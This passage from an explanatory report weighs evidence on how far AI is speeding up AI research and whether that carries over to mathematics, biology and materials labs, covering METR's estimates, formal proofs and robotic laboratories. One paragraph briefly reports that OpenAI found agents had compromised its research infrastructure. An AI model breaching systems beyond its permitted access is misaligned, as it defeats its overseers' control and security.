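This means each researcher does ten days' work in a day. A company would gain less by hiring ten times as many people, because they would get in one another's way. Cotra notes that the result agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of a roughly 12-fold gain. This agreement is weak support, because people have been bad at judging their own speed.

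The argument can also be run in reverse to test METR's estimate. The table applies Cotra's first two steps, with an equal split at each, to the two figures for AI's own contribution. It does not account for improvements becoming harder to find.

| Effect of AI on overall progress | Required speed-up of algorithms | Required speed-up of labour if σ is 1 | Required speed-up of labour if σ is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
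| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times |
| 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times | Impossible |

The last entry is impossible because, with σ at 0.5, extra labour can at most double output. If AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.8 times as fast, then either computing power limits progress less than that case assumes or AI has found ways to use it more efficiently. METR's main estimate would then be some of the best evidence against a hard ceiling, though the lower estimate is compatible with one.

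Kwa estimated that help with code produced a gain of about 2.5 times in the spring, which fits the first row. The estimate left out help with other work and concerned earlier models, so it does not contradict Cotra. But a rise from 2.5 to 10 within months would be extraordinary, and nobody outside the company can confirm it. An acceleration of 1.3 to 1.8 times due to AI is a fair reading of the public evidence, but the labour speed-up behind it is much less certain.

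### Whether the acceleration will compound

Doubling the speed of research is dramatic mainly because of what might follow. If faster research yields better AI researchers, the next doubling should come sooner. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every field, within a year. Mowshowitz writes that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. He emphasises that METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration, though he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He grants that the estimates could be wrong, a bottleneck could still appear, or companies could choose to stop.

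AI progress accelerates only if researchers' productivity grows faster than the amount of research each advance requires. Suppose it takes a year to double the efficiency of AI algorithms, and each doubling requires 30 per cent more research than the last. If every doubling also makes AI researchers 50 per cent more productive, the next one takes 12 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5, or 10.4 months, and the one after that about 9 months. If productivity rises by only 20 per cent, the next doubling takes 13 months and progress slows, even though AI does more of the work each year. METR's assessment covers too short a period to show which of these cases Anthropic resembles.

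Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that fast progress in the laboratory will bring equally fast change elsewhere. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones.

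Their position conflicts only partly with Mowshowitz's, because much of it concerns AI's effects on society, whereas METR measured how models improved. A company could improve its models twice as fast while hospitals and courts adopted them no faster than before. The two positions do conflict over whether checkable tasks are enough to drive AI research itself. If the chasm persists, people will remain in charge of the open-ended work, and Amdahl's law will limit the overall speedup.

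Organisational decisions can also slow research inside AI companies. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened security. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to impose mandatory safety rules. More capable agents may need more such checks, and security reviews do not speed up in proportion to coding.

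### Why the same data leave experts divided

The July 2025 Georgetown workshop came long before METR's assessment, but it helps explain why the assessment did not settle the dispute. Participants kept talking past one another because they had different models of automation in mind, Toner and colleagues found. Toner and colleagues describe four such models, the last two adapted from a post by Kapoor.

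| Model | What happens to the tasks that people still do | What happens to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over all of them | It keeps accelerating |
| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more of them | It levels off, because extra research yields too little |
| Amdahl's law | AI never manages some of them | It speeds up until those tasks set the pace |
| Expanding pie | New kinds of task keep appearing that only people can do | It may be very fast, but still depends on people |

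A twofold speedup is compatible with all four models, since each allows for an early acceleration. Under Amdahl's law, a company could double its speed by fully automating half of the work, and then never go any faster. Mowshowitz treats the absence of an observed bottleneck as a sign that there is none. Toner and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether there is no bottleneck or whether one exists but has not yet begun to matter.

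Other observations would distinguish the models better than an overall factor. Under the expanding pie, researchers would keep getting new kinds of work, while in an explosion they would run out of it. The workshop proposed tracking which tasks people do and the fraction of improvements for which an AI system would deserve to be first author. It also suggested comparing how much computing power companies use for experiments designed by AI and for those designed by people, to show how far managers trust an agent's research judgment.

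OpenAI's report partly answers the question about tasks. Between January and August 2026, agents' work grew in every category, but people kept nearly all of the high-level planning. Amdahl's law predicts this pattern, but the early part of an intelligence explosion would look the same if planning is the last task to be automated. Toner and colleagues describe AI research as a ladder that runs from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and caution that data on the upper rungs may not appear until shortly before full automation.

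## From AI research and mathematics to the laboratory sciences

METR's and OpenAI's figures describe research that runs almost entirely on computers. Premise 5 of the argument for full automation extends the conclusion to chemistry, biology and medicine, where people or machines have to mix powders, grow cells and treat patients. The premise is that AI systems good at AI research will also be good at other sciences, and that those sciences will then speed up as much as AI research. The first claim could be true without the second. For example, a system that designed clinical trials as well as any doctor would automate that part of medicine, even if each trial took as long as before.

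### How many rounds fit into a year

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search. In the latter two fields, computers can score huge numbers of candidate solutions at negligible cost, and this method has improved results on problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and each result is only partly informative.

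Suppose a researcher proposes an idea, tests it, and uses the result to choose the next one. If a proposal takes P hours and a check takes C hours, then

rounds per year = 8,760 ÷ (P + C)

The table compares a person who needs 24 hours for each proposal with an AI system that needs one hour. The time for the proof was measured by checking the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the longest proofs ever written. The other times are round figures for illustration.

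| Check | Time per check | Rounds a year, 24-hour proposals | Rounds a year, 1-hour proposals | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very long computer proof | 28 minutes | 358 | 5,973 | 17 times |
| Small training run | 10 hours | 258 | 796 | 3 times |
| Large training run | 3 weeks | 17 | 17 | 5% |
| Short cell experiment | 1 week | 46 | 52 | 14% |
| Long cell experiment | 3 months | 4 | 4 | 1% |
| Clinical trial | 3 years | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.1% |

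Thinking 24 times faster greatly speeds up mathematics but barely speeds up clinical trials. AI research relies on both fast and slow tests. Agents have done best on small training runs, which are fast, but testing a method in a large run takes about as long as a cell experiment.

Laboratories can run many tests at once, but then someone has to choose the whole batch before seeing any results. Suppose a chemical recipe has four steps, each with ten options, only one of which works. A chemist can tell whether a step works only after getting the earlier ones right. If she settles one step at a time, she needs at most 40 experiments in four rounds. To be sure of finding the right recipe in a single round, she would have to try all 10,000 combinations.

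Uncertain results add further expense because tests have to be repeated, whereas a proof checker needs to be run only once. If a test gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time, running it five times and taking the majority result raises this to 94 per cent, at five times the cost.

Slow checks also affect models' ability, because they do not provide the quick, clear rewards for reinforcement learning that programming does. Zitnik notes that in biomedicine, agents must learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback. A model may therefore acquire judgment about cells more slowly than about code, even if it has read every paper on both.

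### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the strongest case for automation because its results can be checked quickly and with certainty. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected with prime numbers and equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of ½. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, explains that this keeps the primes close to their expected distribution, and that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis.

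The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A proof of this importance usually takes other mathematicians months to check, but this one took them a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies four things:

- The statement is the one in Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, which experts had vetted.
- The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people reported.
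- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, assuming standard set theory.

Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest checker needed just over three minutes on 64 processor threads. The 28 minutes in the table came from another checker on 80 threads.

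Alpöge's own contribution is harder to establish. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. Alpöge had the two of them combining two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and he guided the work to the right setting for combining them in the real one. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". For instance, Claude suggested how many times to repeat a key construction, an answer Alpöge expected would astonish other mathematicians. His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day it released its 722 manuscripts, and ends less than six weeks later.

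On this account, Claude supplied original mathematical ideas, which is much more than filling in details. But a specialist chose the approach, and choosing a good one is a large part of research judgment. Nobody has shown that Claude would have found it alone. The account also comes from the specialist, who works for the company that makes Claude.

Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who says that for three decades people had named this problem in advance as a warning sign. That counters the suspicion that companies advertise whichever famous problems turn out to be easy for AI. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI. Even if he is right, his prediction excludes much of biology, because a single experiment is seldom a definite test.

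### Fermat's Last Theorem and the finite simple groups

In two other large projects of 2026, agents translated existing human proofs into Lean. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem. They wrote 13 million lines of code and followed a simplified version of the proof that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. The only mathematical input from people was occasional instructions from the researcher Tianyi Peng, who told the agents, for example, that one theorem sounded like a high priority.

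People mattered more in organising the work. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng and colleagues at Columbia University. The platform keeps a map of the theorems and shows agents what they could prove next.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has a five-year grant of £1 million to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. He compiled Anthropic's code for the same theorem himself and searched it for tricks. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he wrote that the result "adds nothing" to the mathematics, but that mathematicians will be able to formalise new research as they produce it. At list prices, the computation would have cost about $300,000. None of the code can enter Mathlib at present because Mathlib's human reviewers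 already have more than 600 active submissions waiting.

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues name 31 contributors and publish the blueprint they gave the agents at the start.

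This project did add to mathematics by exposing 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, one of which required a different route to a major theorem, and by producing a new result in group theory. Axiom consulted several of the experts whose work underlies the classification. Of the three projects, the one that received the least mathematical direction from people also had the best-documented route to follow.

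### Proving a conjecture and choosing one

People had stated all three theorems long before any agent began work. The agents did choose thousands of smaller goals along the way, and the Fermat project alone proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. But such choices are easier to judge when the target is fixed, because a lemma is worth proving if it helps prove the theorem. There is no such test for whether a new conjecture is worth proving. A proof checker tests only whether a proof is correct, so it cannot replace the criteria for what is interesting that Lenat had to write into AM by hand.

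Claude showed a little more initiative in an earlier result. Somebody asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, and it failed but found something else about the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an unintended by-product. Claude offered to write it up and recommended that a human number theorist validate it. Research judgment includes recognising when a failed attempt has produced something worth reporting, although a person had still chosen the subject.

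Researchers also need to understand a result to decide what to study next. Alpöge released no human-readable version of his proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at one passed 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument greatly. Until they do, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not which of the proof's new ideas would help with other problems.

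### Adam, Eve and the yeast laboratory at Chalmers

Machines ran whole rounds of laboratory research long before language models. Ross King's robot Adam, whose results appeared in 2009, studied brewer's yeast. Its software held a model of yeast metabolism in which some reactions had no known gene. Adam proposed genes that might be responsible, selected strains lacking them, grew these with different nutrients, and used the growth curves to judge each proposal. King's team had built the model and the robot, and people kept it supplied with materials. The team then confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

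King's second robot, Eve, searched for drugs. It tested part of a library of chemicals on yeast cells carrying enzymes from parasites, then used the results to predict which other chemicals were worth testing. People chose the diseases and designed the cells. Eve's screening indicated that triclosan, an antibacterial ingredient of toothpaste, blocks an enzyme of the malaria parasite, and researchers verified this with separate tests on the enzyme.

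In September 2026, King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a new version of Eve that uses language models and automated reasoning. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that the researchers gave the system information on the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. The system then worked in a closed loop, identifying questions, recommending experiments, evaluating the outcomes and refining its account of the yeast. Laboratory experiments within the project confirmed the findings, but this is a weaker check than replication by another group.

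King and his co-author Ievgeniia Tiukova say that, for now, such systems will take over routine cycles of hypothesis and test but not replace scientists. People still set the priorities and interpret the wider significance. This is roughly level 3 on King's scale of autonomy, which goes up to 5.

All these systems worked with yeast, which limits what anyone can infer from them. Yeast is cheap, safe and easy to keep, its population can double in about an hour and a half, and biologists know its genes exceptionally well. Yeast experiments are about as close as biology comes to having an automatic verifier. A loop that works on yeast may not work on human tumours, for the same reason that success at tasks with a fixed score did not carry over to open questions in AI research.

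### New materials that may not have been new

The A-Lab at Berkeley makes inorganic materials, such as compounds for batteries, from powders. In 2023 its builders reported in *Nature* that in 17 days it had autonomously made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted. People chose the targets from databases of compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software proposed the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an instrument measured how each product scattered X-rays. Software then identified the product from the scattering pattern and, if the recipe had failed, suggested another.

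The dispute was over whether the A-Lab had identified its products correctly. A crystal in which two metals occupy fixed positions can produce an X-ray pattern very similar to that of a known compound in which they are mixed at random. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues reanalysed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials, largely because many of its products were probably known compounds with this kind of disorder. The journal later published a correction. In *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, Sisson (2026) takes the episode as evidence that people still have to verify and interpret what such laboratories produce.

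The robots had quickly made real substances. The error was in an automatic check that was much weaker than a proof checker. A loop that relies on such a check will keep building on its mistakes, so running it faster would have produced more doubtful materials.

According to Sisson's 2026 report, the laboratory now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but it still needs people to fix faults. A jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply of powder can stop everything, and the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert, logs in from bed, looks through the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team attached a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

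If an overnight laboratory run has 200 mechanical steps and each works 99.5 per cent of the time, the chance that they all work is only 37 per cent. Better reasoning would help a system diagnose a jammed rack, but a person or robot would still have to free it. Laboratory automation therefore depends on progress in robotics, which mathematical proofs and programming tests don't measure.

### The 950 agents and the question of credit

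On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had opened a molecular biology laboratory and that a system of 950 Claude agents had made the laboratory's first discovery. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), the agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test the agents' reports by experiment.

After searching DNA data for 21 hours, the agents found a pattern of repeats around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described this pattern before and compared it to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Some biologists were angry. One wrote that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part, in a widely shared post that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. Critics also pointed to earlier research and accused the company of exaggerating.

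The history of CRISPR supports the biologist's point. Researchers in Japan noticed the repeats in 1987. An experiment showed in 2007 that they help bacteria resist viruses, and in 2012 other researchers turned the system into a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Most of those 25 years came after the step that corresponds to the agents' finding. Progress might have been faster with 950 agents reading the literature, since much of the delay occurred because few people took an interest. But each stage still needed experiments that no search of existing data could replace.

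The argument over who made the discovery is partly about what "discovery" means. Anthropic presents its system as the discoverer, not as an instrument like a microscope. Others reply that new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools, so naming a single discoverer misdescribes science. Which steps the system performed matters more for premise 5. The agents sifted a large body of data and selected something worth testing, and MIT Technology Review acknowledges that this narrowing down is valuable in itself. People chose the field, built the laboratory and did the experimental work. The announcement is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up the search for hypotheses in biology, but very little evidence that it can determine whether they are true.

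### Whether reasoning can replace experiments

People who expect laboratory science to follow mathematics can argue that, even if cells grow no faster, a better reasoner would skip many of the experiments scientists now run. Eve already did this by predicting which chemicals were worth testing. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, often gives in minutes an answer that used to take months of measurement. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10 to 30 per cent, companies would need about three candidates for each approved drug instead of ten, and trials with the same number of patients and hospitals could yield three times as many drugs.

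The opposing view is that physical experiments limit the speed of research, however well an AI reasons. Simulations are reliable only where the relevant facts are already known. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had measured over decades, and few other areas of biology have a comparable dataset. Some delays are also unavoidable, because a trial of whether a drug improves five-year survival takes at least five years.

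Suppose a drug needs eight laboratory rounds of three months each and then six years of trials, for a total of eight years. Halving the number of rounds saves one year, or 12.5 per cent. Eliminating them saves 25 per cent, the limit under Amdahl's law if the trials stay the same. The threefold gain from better candidates is compatible with this limit because it refers to how many drugs arrive each year, not how long each one takes.

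The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many current experiments are avoidable, which probably varies by field. Materials science has fairly good simulations and tests that take days, so it could become much more like AI research. Medicine has poor simulations of the whole body and tests that take years. Much of a trial's length comes from recruiting patients and obtaining approvals. Institutions could shorten these steps, but better hypotheses alone would not make them do so.

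Specialists in automated science mostly expect people to remain involved. In their December survey, *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to handle exploration and execution on a large scale while people frame the problems and exercise critical judgment. Zitnik likewise expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue, with AI reviewing hypotheses against each new result. But the field is moving fast, and similar expectations about mathematics have held up poorly. These expectations could be tested directly by counting how many physical experiments each confirmed finding takes as models improve. If the number falls steeply in human cells and animals as well as in yeast, reasoning is replacing experiments.
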